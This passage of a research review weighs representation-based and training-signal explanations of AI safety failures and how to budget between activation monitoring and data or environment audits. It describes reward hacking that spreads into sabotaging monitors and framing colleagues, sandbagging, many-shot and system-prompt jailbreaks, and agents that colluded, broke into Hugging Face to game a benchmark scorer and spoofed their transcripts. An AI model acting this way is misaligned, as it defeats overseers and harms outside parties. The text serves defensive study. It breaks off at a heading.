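The results mostly agree once we account for the type of objection. When the user named a wrong answer, OLMo 3 gave in almost every time even before DPO, so the rate could hardly rise. In Yang and colleagues' factual test, the user also pushes a specific wrong answer, and sycophancy rises slightly. The large rise appears only for objections that offer no alternative. Tülu 3 became less sycophantic after DPO on both kinds of factual test. "Sycophancy" therefore covers several behaviours that change differently during training, and a developer who measures only one could blame the wrong stage.

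Yang and colleagues also screened the training data, much as one would with a persona vector. They built a sycophancy direction from pairs of answers that agreed or disagreed with the user's opinion and projected samples from every dataset onto it. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model came from supervised fine-tuning, which also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. But Yang and colleagues did not retrain any model without the suspect data, and they caution that a high projection does not prove causation. Many high-scoring examples contained named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly measure tone. Counting examples can also mislead, since 75,000 neutral-looking pairs were enough to more than double OLMo's rate of giving in.

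Preference training may also have had an indirect influence through the fine-tuning data, much of which came from frontier models that had undergone preference training themselves. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence.

Human raters seem to favour agreement only slightly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) audited three collections of human preferences. Raters preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. On false moral or personal claims, though, raters in one collection favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points.

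Bhattacharjee and colleagues define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, a stricter definition than one that counts every time a model sides with the user. They audited the human labels but did not train a model on them, so their result does not show that the data are safe. OLMo 3's preference pairs would have passed a similar check, because the chosen responses agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones.

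### Traits that pass through numbers

Subliminal learning is a more extreme case of data whose content gives no warning. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. The lists contained nothing a human reader would object to, but a student model trained only on them sometimes came to name the same animal as its favourite.

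Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it in small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families but not in Llama 3.1. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights *W*₀ fixed and adds a small correction:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*) · *BA*

Here *B* and *A* are narrow matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank *r* limits its complexity. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. When the teacher had a preference for wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512. Without the training, it mentioned them in 8.9%.

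The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. A student trained with a prompt that named ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% when tested with Qwen's default prompt. A developer who tests a fine-tuned model should therefore include the prompt from its training data, or the test may miss what the model learned.

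These limits may not apply to every model. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, whose workings OpenAI does not publish. LoRA is also widely used, so an artefact of LoRA can still affect real products. The sycophancy in OLMo 3 is a more pressing problem for auditors because it appeared in a released model that AllenAI had trained in its usual way.

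### Causes an audit can locate

Filtering works only if a limited set of examples causes the behaviour, as seems to have been true of OLMo 2's harmful answers. Otherwise, an audit can find the cause only if it lies in some known property of how the data were made. Blank and colleagues could test OLMo 3's teacher models because AllenAI had documented which models wrote the responses. They could not do the same for Tülu 3's official data, whose documentation does not identify the model behind each response. Developers can easily record which model wrote each response when they generate the data, but this may be impossible to reconstruct later.

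Some causes meet neither condition. Pretraining text has a vast number of authors, and training a large model from scratch on several versions of it would be extremely expensive. A behaviour may also depend on information the model receives only in use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before each question, and inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. A developer trying to prevent that by auditing data would first have to find out what led the models to defer to a profile.

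## Which explanation fits which failures

A short profile of the user can make a model more deferential without changing its weights. The representation account seems to fit failures like this because they begin after training ends, and the training-signal account seems to fit reward hacking because training rewards it. Researchers have tested both impressions by changing the context, the reward or the activations while holding the rest as constant as they could.

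### A request that drifts as the context grows

A model may refuse a harmful request on its own but answer it at the end of a long context full of harmful material. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept such a request fixed and doubled the amount of harmful material before it four times. At each length they recorded the activation at the request's last token in two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

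They tracked the activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They fitted two such directions to separate harmful and harmless prompts, which gave a flat map with a harmful side and a harmless side. In both models, the request started on the harmful side and moved steadily across as the context grew, until at the greatest length it lay entirely on the harmless side.

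Chen and colleagues explain the drift by comparing the context to training. Suppose a developer trained the model on *N* harmful examples with one small step of size η. To a first approximation, the activation *Z* of the request *x* would move by

Δ*Z*(*x*) ≈ −(η/*N*) Σᵢ ∇*Z*(*x*) · ∇*L*ᵢ

where *L*ᵢ is the loss on example *i* and the gradients are with respect to the weights. They present this as a proof that the context moves the activation in the direction harmful training would. But the formula describes a training step, and it applies to the context only if reading the examples changes the model as training on them would. For that they rely on earlier research into how models learn from examples in a prompt. One result they use treats the effect of a piece of context on a layer as a simple change to the layer's weights. The same is true of harmless text, so this result can't show that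 the change resembles harmful training.

The map shows only a correlation between the drift and the model's failures. Activations may shift as any context gets longer, so length, rather than harmful content, could cause some of the drift.

A stronger test would move the activation back without changing the context. Chen and colleagues instead add a fixed example of a harmful request and its refusal after the user's request, which greatly reduces the success of attacks that rely on long contexts. They argue that the example pushes the request's activation back to the harmful side. But in models of this kind, a token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones, so later text cannot change the request's activation. The defence must work through the later tokens, which makes its success weak evidence about the drift.

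If the drift is real, a probe that reads only the last token of a harmful request could misclassify the request as harmless just when the model is about to answer it. A probe that reads every token, like those for Gemini, has a better chance of catching the request because the harmful material is still in the context.

The comparison with training also makes the two accounts harder to tell apart, since the context would act as a bad training signal received while the model runs. An audit of the training signal can't remove it because the user hasn't written it yet. Safety training on long contexts might still help if the original training included too few of them.

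### The same input under different system prompts

For *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (August 2026), the researchers kept the whole harmful input fixed and changed only the system prompt. They wrote attacks for seven open models in their default state, using three automated methods and 50 harmful requests. They then sent the same attacks to each model under five ordinary system prompts, which described personalities such as sociable or anxious and had nothing to do with safety. Here are some of the success rates:

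| Model and attack method | Default state | Range under the five prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, first method | 2% | 10–58% |
| Llama 2 13B, first method | 14% | 6–38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first method | 90% | 38–86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, first method | 92% | 90–96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second method | 54% | 2–58% |

In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and method, at least one of the five system prompts made the attack more successful. Plain harmful requests never succeeded with any of them, so the system prompt mattered only when combined with an attack.

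No personality was safe or unsafe in general. A conscientious personality raised one method's success rate on Llama 2 7B by 56 percentage points and left another method's at 16%. On Llama 2 13B, the researchers reworded each prompt in ten ways and found that the five personalities kept the same ranking, so the meaning of the prompts had a consistent effect there. The wording also had an effect, because the average success rate rose for all five personalities after the rewording, for example from 6% to 18.4% for an agreeable one.

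The experiment shows that the system prompt causes the difference in success, since nothing else changed. It is much less certain whether it does so through a particular internal state. A probe trained on Llama 2 13B's last activation before the answer predicted whether an attack would succeed with an AUROC of 0.971 to 0.976. A system prompt's average position along the probe's direction also correlated with its success rate (*r* = 0.94).

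That correlation adds little evidence beyond the AUROC. A probe that separates successes from failures so well will almost inevitably give a higher average score to prompts with more successes, and the correlation was calculated from only a handful of prompts. Each request also appeared six times in the data, so the probe may have been trained on a test request paired with another prompt. On 15 role prompts that users had shared online, such as one for a philosophy tutor, the AUROC fell to 0.890 and the correlation to 0.61. The researchers state that they have not shown that the direction plays a causal role, which would take an intervention like Lu and colleagues' activation capping.

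These results are also a problem for the stronger version of the representation account, in which a model has a recognisable safe state and fails when it leaves that state. Under the first method, Llama 3.1 8B was less safe in its default state, the obvious candidate for the safe state, than under any of the five prompts. The researchers suggest that safety training may not generalise evenly across states. That would be mismatched generalisation, a gap in the training signal that shows up as a difference in activations. Whether or not they are right, a developer who tests a model only with an empty system prompt may get a poor estimate of its safety in a customer's product.

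### From reward hacking to broad misalignment

The question for the training-signal account is whether a faulty reward teaches a model more than the behaviour it reinforces. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) concluded that it can. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), reproduced the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute and describe how it worked.

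MacDiarmid and colleagues first gave a model knowledge of ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its prompt or through invented documents added to its training. They next trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks where the cheats worked. They then ran six tests unrelated to those tasks, which examined, for example, the model's stated goals and whether it would disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague. Models that had learned to cheat also behaved badly on these tests.

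Three mitigations worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which leaves the faulty reward in place but tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable. Golechha and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment arises when a model generalises from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". A model with permission to cheat has less reason to generalise this way. All three mitigations change training, as the training-signal account would recommend, but inoculation prompting shows that the reward alone does not determine what a model learns from it.

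Golechha and colleagues tested whether the result depended on Anthropic's own models and training methods, which are not public. They used two open families, OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion), and programming problems with three loopholes. In one version, the prompt included a description of the loopholes and an instruction not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most settings. In the other version, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented documents about the loopholes, and the later prompts omitted the description. Only the OLMo models learned to use the loopholes in this version.

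They then applied four of Anthropic's six tests, with a stricter judge that no longer counted confused or evasive answers as misaligned. The table gives the share of misaligned responses from the OLMo models that had learned about the loopholes from documents:

| Model and run | General questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, first run | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
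| OLMo 7B, second run | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| OLMo 32B, first run | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| OLMo 32B, second run | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the misalignment came from one test. The overall scores for these runs, 5.7% to 12.8%, match the sum of the four tests' rates divided by six, as if the rates were zero on the two tests that Golechha and colleagues dropped. A plain average of the four rates would be 1.5 times as high, from 8.6% to 19.3%.

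To isolate the effect of cheating, Golechha and colleagues trained control copies the same way but with the loopholes closed. OLMo 32B scored significantly higher than its control. The result for OLMo 7B was less clear because its control had also become somewhat misaligned.

Several of Anthropic's findings did not hold in other models. The models cheated consistently but did not consistently become broadly misaligned. The invented documents made OLMo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, whereas Anthropic had reported no such effect. Cheating therefore can't be the only source of misalignment in those two models. When Golechha and colleagues tried six training prompts on OLMo 7B, the inoculation prompts produced the highest rates of framing a colleague and disrupting a monitor. These results don't support inoculation, though they may well be noise, since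 each prompt had only one run and rates were low on most tests.

The KL penalty keeps a model close to its starting point. When the penalty was higher, models often reasoned about solving a problem honestly but then cheated, which would be harder to catch by monitoring their reasoning. These models also became less misaligned, at least in the few runs that allow a comparison.

The open models may have memorised three simple cheats without learning anything more general, or they may associate cheating less strongly with bad character than Claude does. They may also resist this kind of generalisation whatever causes it. OLMo 32B's overall score rose by only about 4 percentage points when Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned it on insecure code, the method that had made GPT-4o broadly misaligned.

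The two studies give much stronger evidence that a faulty reward leads to cheating than that cheating leads to broad misalignment. Whether cheating has that broader effect seems to depend on the model, the earlier stages of training and perhaps what the prompt says about cheating. Auditing an environment can be worthwhile either way, because closing the loopholes prevents the cheating itself.

### Restoring the refusal direction

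*Behind Harmful Compliance* (April 2026) compares the two accounts most directly, by applying one repair to models that became unsafe in different ways. The researchers made three copies each of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They removed the refusal direction from the first copy's weights, fine-tuned the second on harmful answers, and trained the third by reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded harmful answers. All the altered models then complied with nearly every harmful request.

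The repair shifts the amount of the refusal direction *v* in the altered model's activation from α towards α₀, its value in the original model. With a strength of λ, the repaired activation is

*h*′ = *h* + λ(α₀ − α)*v*

If α₀ is 5 and α is 1, setting λ to 1 adds 4 units of the direction and restores the original amount. Setting λ to 1.5 adds 6 units and overshoots. The researchers tried different layers and values of λ and kept the best result.

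They also tested whether the altered models would refuse if the prompt asked them to consider safety first. The harm scores in the table run from 1 to 5. The last column gives results on a school mathematics test, where the original Qwen scored 83.8% and the original Llama 76.9%.

| Alteration | Effect of restoring the direction | Harm score without and with the safety prompt | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
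| Refusal direction removed | Strong repair | Moderate fall for Qwen, larger fall for Llama | Qwen 84.7%, Llama 77.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Partial repair | Qwen 5.0 → 1.0, Llama 5.0 → 2.7 | Qwen 83.7%, Llama 77.5% |
| Fine-tuning | Almost none | Qwen 4.8 → 4.1, Llama 4.9 → 2.5 | Qwen 74.6%, Llama 2.4% |

The first row is best understood as a check on the method. The researchers had removed the refusal direction themselves, so it is no surprise that putting it back helped. The result shows that the repair works when the problem is a missing refusal direction, which makes the other two rows informative.

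After reinforcement learning, the models complied with harmful requests, even though they still had much of the refusal direction and rated those requests as violations about as strongly as the original models did. The training-signal account explains this well, because the reward changed how the models used information they already had. A probe for harmful requests would probably still work on such a model, even though restoring the refusal direction only partly repairs the model.

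After fine-tuning, the models no longer judged harmful requests reliably, and their activations had changed throughout the network, so little remained that the repair could use. It seems a developer would have to correct the data and train again.

That conclusion needs some caution because the fine-tuning badly damaged the models. Llama's mathematics score fell from 76.9% to 2.4%, so the repair may have failed because the model was broken in general. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was also 100 times as high in fine-tuning as in reinforcement learning, and the researchers acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference. They call the fine-tuned models' response to the safety prompt negligible, but the fine-tuned Llama's harm score fell to 2.5, slightly below that of the Llama model altered by reinforcement learning.

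A failed repair along one direction doesn't rule out a repair along several, and other studies suggest that refusal involves more than one direction. The method also requires the original safe model, whose activations supply α₀ for every prompt, so it can't help a developer whose model was never safe. The results come from two small models with one training run per setting, and the researchers warn that their tests do not prove that a safety representation survives, disappears or can be repaired in practice.

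Another experiment in the same work tests the training-signal explanation by correcting part of the reward. Reinforcement learning for harmful compliance had also taught the models to claim that they had done impossible things and to invent facts about things that don't exist. When asked about things that don't exist, Llama invented facts 97% of the time, up from 16% before the training. After 50 more updates that rewarded it for admitting its limits, the rate fell to 2%. Qwen's rate fell less, from 98.8% to 78.8%.

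The new reward barely affected harmful compliance, which fell from 80.7% to 75.6% in Llama and from 74.4% to 73.6% in Qwen. The correction acted mainly on the behaviour it targeted, so an auditor who corrects one fault in a reward cannot assume that this will also remove what the model learned from the other faults.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating several models on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards, and describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

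The first explanation, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, was that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the benchmark. Fortune also reported that OpenAI saw no malicious intent. A month later, two investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a different account after six days at OpenAI.

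*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole benchmark within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the agents broke in to learn how the scoring program worked. Both accounts describe agents trying to get a score they had not earned, which is reward hacking on a much larger scale than reading a hidden test file.

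About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. As noze also reports, 7% of the transcripts investigators examined were spoofed, so the agents' written reasoning is not a fully reliable record of what they did or why.

Even a correct account of the agents' motive would not explain what caused it. Earlier training may have rewarded agents for raising their scores by any means available, as the training-signal account would predict. If OpenAI used ExploitGym only for evaluation, the benchmark's scoring program gave the agents a chance to cheat but could not have trained them to, so fixing it would not remove the tendency.

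The conditions of the evaluation may also have contributed. The safeguards were weaker than usual, and a benchmark about exploiting software encourages behaviour that would be inappropriate elsewhere. The agents also read many messages from other agents that were already cheating. This could have shifted their activations much as a long harmful context might, though that is speculative.

Two experiments would help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI could retrain a model without the environments that rewarded cheating and repeat the evaluation. It could also run agents from the existing model in the same evaluation without the messages, record their activations, and test whether restoring those activations stops the cheating when the messages are present. METR has asked AI companies for investigations of this general kind. The Decoder reports that METR wants to know which motives drive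 such incidents and how training and deployment produce them.

The incident also shows that detection is only part of the problem. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had already found unexpected ways to communicate with one another in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. A better probe helps with the missed signs but not with the failure to act on the others.

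### Matching failures to methods

The table below lists the better-supported explanation for each kind of failure. The evidence is often partial, and a method can work even when the explanation behind it is wrong, as probes did on models trained to have hidden goals.

| Failure | Better-supported account | Strength of the evidence | Methods that could act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User misuse | Representation, with gaps in safety training as a likely deeper cause | Moderate for role-play, where activation capping prevented many harmful responses. **Weak** for ordinary system prompts, where the link to activations is a correlation | Probes backed by a second classifier, circuit breakers, latent adversarial training, safety training on more varied prompts |
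| Reward hacking | Training-signal | Strong in controlled training, where models hacked far less with correct rewards. **Weak** for the Hugging Face incident, whose origin in training is unknown | Audits of tests, environments and reward models, with probes to catch what the audits miss |
| Sycophancy | Training-signal | Moderate. Reversing the preference labels nearly removed one form of it in OLMo 3, but other forms and models behaved differently | Audits of reward models and of the models that wrote the training data, penalties on the sycophancy direction during training |
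| Drift in long contexts | Representation | **Weak**. The drift accompanies the failures in two small models, but nobody has shown that it causes them | Probes that read every token, activation capping, safety reminders in the context, safety training on long contexts |
| Broad misalignment after training | Training-signal for the origin, representation for how it affects answers | Strong for fine-tuning on wrong answers. **Weak** for reward hacking, where the replication was inconsistent | Audits of data and environments, retraining on good examples, inoculation prompting (**weak**), monitoring of persona features (**weak**) |

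## Dividing a fixed safety budget between the two

A developer can use either approach against reward hacking. Auditing removes the exploits that train a model to cheat, while activation methods detect or suppress cheating in a model that has already learned it.

### Reading and steering reward hacks

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a monitor for three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on answers that exploit a scoring rule and a control copy on ordinary instructions. Sparse autoencoders turned the activations at the last four layers into features, and linear classifiers used these features to estimate, for each token, whether the activations came from the hacking copy. The monitor averaged the estimates over tokens and layers and reported a hack if the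 average was at least 0.5.

Wilhelm and colleagues tested their monitor on models not used to train it, which were fine-tuned on mixtures with 5% to 90% hacking examples. Its F1 scores, measured against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers, were between 0.76 and 0.95. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacks caught, and 1 is perfect. The score also depends on how common hacks are. If 80% of a model's answers are hacks, a monitor that flags everything scores 0.89. The paper gives neither the share of hacks nor a false-alarm rate, so a developer can't tell how many false alarms to expect. The classifiers also learned to tell two models apart, and may have relied on differences unrelated to hacking, such as writing style.

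In Llama, the signal was strongest early in the reasoning, which leaves time to stop the answer, but in Qwen it rose towards the end.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) changed Qwen3.5-27B's activations while it worked on programming tasks with corrupted tests that only a cheating solution could pass. They found one direction by comparing activations in sentences where the model planned to cheat with those where it declined, then capped activations along it, much as Lu and colleagues did with the Assistant Axis. They optimised a second vector to make statements such as "I should not cheat here" more likely, and added it to every activation during reasoning.

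| | Cheats on corrupted tests | Submits an honest attempt | Solves the same tasks with correct tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Written rules against cheating in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Capping the cheating direction | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Adding the optimised direction | 0% | 92% | 82% |

Each figure comes from 60 attempts, so the true cheating rate in the last row could be as high as 4%, and the differences in tasks solved may be noise. The written rules worked about as well as steering. Meek and colleagues argue that rules are more fragile, because one sentence telling the model to disregard them undid most of the improvement. They don't report how steering performs when the prompt contains that sentence.

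Steering transferred only partly to questions outside programming. The model cheated on 42% of these without steering, 28% with the first direction and 23% with the optimised one. A new direction, optimised for this kind of question, reduced cheating to 6% but raised the share of degenerate answers from 4% to 11%. At a lower strength, the new direction reduced cheating to 12%, with 6% degenerate answers. Steering away from cheating with the first direction also pushes the model towards finishing its task, which could make it give up too early.

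A monitor does not change a model's tendency to cheat, and steering suppresses that tendency only while the intervention runs. Repairing a training environment keeps future training from rewarding one exploit. It does not fix exploits nobody has found, change models already trained, or remove opportunities to cheat that a model meets after training. The corrupted tests were one such opportunity, so correcting them would have removed the chance to cheat without changing the model.

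Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a strong reason to repair environments anyway. Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments where models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several released models, did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations. A model trained on repaired versions of the 80 environments would have been a better control, because the comparison Anthropic describes does not separate the effect of the faults from the effect of the extra reinforcement learning.

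### Blind audits and what the auditors could see

An auditing game can show which kinds of access help people find a problem. In such a game, one group trains a model with a hidden flaw, and auditors who don't know the flaw try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a model that had learned to conceal a reward-hacking objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective.

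Four teams are too few to rank the tools, and nobody can play again after learning the answer. Anthropic therefore gave the same game to AI agents (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*). An agent with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools found the hidden goal 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were both key to winning, so auditors benefited from both kinds of access, at least on this model. The success rates may be inflated because Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent.

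*AuditBench* covers far more models but does not let the investigator search training data. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools. The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool did not use activations; it had another model write varied openings, which the target continued as plain text.

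Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models. On models with the most thorough training against confession, the same tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. In one case, a sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming in a model that hardcoded answers to programming tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

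In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), human auditors had to decide which of five models were deliberately underperforming, without knowing how the models had been trained. After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes, they had classified one model correctly. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they had classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from guessing. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so it was better at removing deliberate underperformance than at detecting it.

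Audits can do better when the model isn't hiding anything. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a human working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to openly sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones.

How researchers build the test models also affects which tools look useful. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, retrained 80 models from an earlier study with DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning, keeping the same hidden rules. The retrained models had better general abilities. A simple method that translates activations into words tended to improve more at revealing the rule in models whose abilities had improved more. Test models damaged by their training can therefore make activation tools look worse than they are. Other planted behaviours leave unusually clear traces, which makes the tools look better than they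 are. Developers should be cautious about using success rates on planted flaws to divide a budget.

### A budget in numbers

A simple model can at least show which quantities matter. The value of method *m* is the harm it prevents in a year:

*V*ₘ = Σₖ *f*ₖ · *h*ₖ · *c*ₘₖ · *s*ₘₖ

For each kind of failure *k*, *f* is the number of failures a year and *h* is the harm each one causes. *c* is the share of those failures that the method catches or prevents, and *s* is the fraction of *c* that remains after attackers adapt and the developer retrains the model.

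The following numbers are invented. "Runtime failures" are those that fit the representation account, and "taught failures" are those that fit the training-signal account.

| Share caught × share surviving | Activation monitoring | Training-signal audit |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime failures | 70% × 80% = 56% | 15% × 80% = 12% |
| Taught failures | 40% × 50% = 20% | 60% × 70% = 42% |

Suppose there are 100 failures a year and each does one unit of harm. If the representation account dominates and 80 of them are runtime failures, spending everything on monitoring prevents

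80 × 0.56 + 20 × 0.20 = 48.8 units

and spending everything on audits prevents 18.0. If the training-signal account dominates and 80 are taught failures, the figures are 27.2 and 36.0. The two methods are equally good when runtime failures cause a third of the harm.

The share of harm matters here, not the share of incidents. With 20 runtime and 80 taught failures, monitoring becomes the better choice if each runtime failure does more than twice the harm of a taught one. A developer could estimate the shares by checking whether a corrected training signal would have prevented each past incident.

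Developers can also buy some of each, and the first hours spent on a method probably achieve the most. Suppose that value grows with the square root of spending, so a quarter of the budget buys half of a method's full value. If a share *b* goes to monitoring, the total is

*V* = *V*_M · √*b* + *V*_A · √(1 − *b*)

where *V*_M and *V*_A are the values of spending everything on monitoring or on audits. The total is highest when *b* = *V*_M² / (*V*_M² + *V*_A²).

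| Harm prevented | If 80% are runtime failures | If 80% are taught failures |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on monitoring | 48.8 | 27.2 |
| Everything on audits | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| Even split | 47.2 | 44.7 |
| Best split | 52.0 (88% on monitoring) | 45.1 (36% on monitoring) |
| Split that suits the other belief | 43.8 | 38.0 |

A developer who acts on the wrong belief loses 16% of the achievable value in either case. An even split loses 9% in one case and 1% in the other. If both beliefs seem equally likely, the best choice is to spend about 66% on monitoring, but an even split prevents nearly as much harm on average (46.0 units compared with 46.6). The square root makes the first money spent on either method very productive, so the results favour mixed budgets by construction.

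The survival shares are probably the hardest to estimate. If attackers adapt so well that only 40% of the monitor's catch of runtime failures survives, instead of 80%, monitoring is the better choice only when runtime failures cause more than 58% of the harm. A developer can partly offset such losses by paying to refit the monitor, since refitting restored most of the accuracy that the probes of Fel and colleagues had lost in further training. The money for refitting has to come out of the monitoring budget.

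### When two methods miss the same failure

Adding the two values assumes that monitoring and audits never stop the same failure, which is unrealistic. Suppose each method catches 80% of failures. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss exactly the same failures, the second method adds nothing and 20% get through. In general, with miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, the share that both miss is

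*m*₁*m*₂ + *r* · √( *m*₁(1 − *m*₁) · *m*₂(1 − *m*₂) )

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. For two methods that each miss 20%, this is 4% + 16% × *r*. A correlation of only 0.25 doubles the share that gets past both, from 4% to 8%.

The auditing games suggest that reading transcripts and reading activations often fail in the same cases. Taylor and colleagues describe harmless models whose odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, made their transcripts look suspicious and also caused false alarms in probes. One behaviour in *AuditBench* was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Ordinary chat rarely revealed it, and none of the activation tools helped. A tool that made the model write the user's messages found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic.

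Those comparisons are between different ways of examining a finished model. A probe and an environment audit have less in common, since an auditor can find a leaked answer in a sandbox regardless of how the model represents cheating. They could still miss the same problems. If a developer fits the probe to examples of cheating that the audit found, the probe may miss whatever the audit missed. The same language model might also label the probe's examples and review the environments, so its mistakes could affect both. And if nobody has thought of a behaviour like OpenAI's goblins, neither a probe nor a list of biases will cover it.

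A developer could measure the overlap by planting known faults in some environments, training a model there, and recording which faults the audit missed and which resulting behaviours the probe missed. The examples used to train the probe would have to come from elsewhere.

### Speed, upkeep and access

An audit of the training signal can prevent a model from learning harmful behaviour, but its fixes reach users only after more training. An activation probe works on the model already in use. It may prevent harm if it runs live and can block an action, but at best it limits the damage if someone only reads its alarms afterwards. Before the incidents of July 2026, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact, although it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time.

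Monitors are quick to adjust. Meek and colleagues built their directions from 24 recorded attempts. Repairing the training signal can mean discarding work. In February 2026, Anthropic saw its model Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and adding disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

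Both methods also require ongoing work, since probes need refitting and audits need repeating. Monitors that read text use more compute than probes. *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors.

For anyone other than the original developer, access may determine how to divide the budget. A company that uses a model through an ordinary API can't read its activations or inspect its training data. One that downloads an open-weight model can run probes on its activations, but it can audit the training signal only if the developer has published it, as AllenAI did for OLMo.

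### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they do

Both companies have named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of their recent problems (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had started repairing its environments before the July incidents. By spring it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, so in April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for exploits, broken tasks or other faults, and allowed them back only after repairs. Some faulty environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

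After the incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier environments for several weeks and added a classifier that detects attempts to escape during training. It modified the classifier to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it. Anthropic doesn't say whether the classifier reads activations.

OpenAI has also invested in both monitoring and training. The safeguards it announced in August include closer monitoring, stronger isolation of test environments and fewer vulnerabilities for models to exploit, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). New tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and automatically pause the work if nobody resolves the alert in that time, Fortune reports. OpenAI describes the expanded monitoring as chain-of-thought monitoring, so it reads text rather than activations.

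A good part of the effort went to containment rather than to monitoring or audits. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. OpenAI kept many workloads paused until it could move them to more secure systems. Containment limits what a model can do even when no one knows why it misbehaves, so it competes with monitoring and audits for the same engineers.

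### Which to fund first

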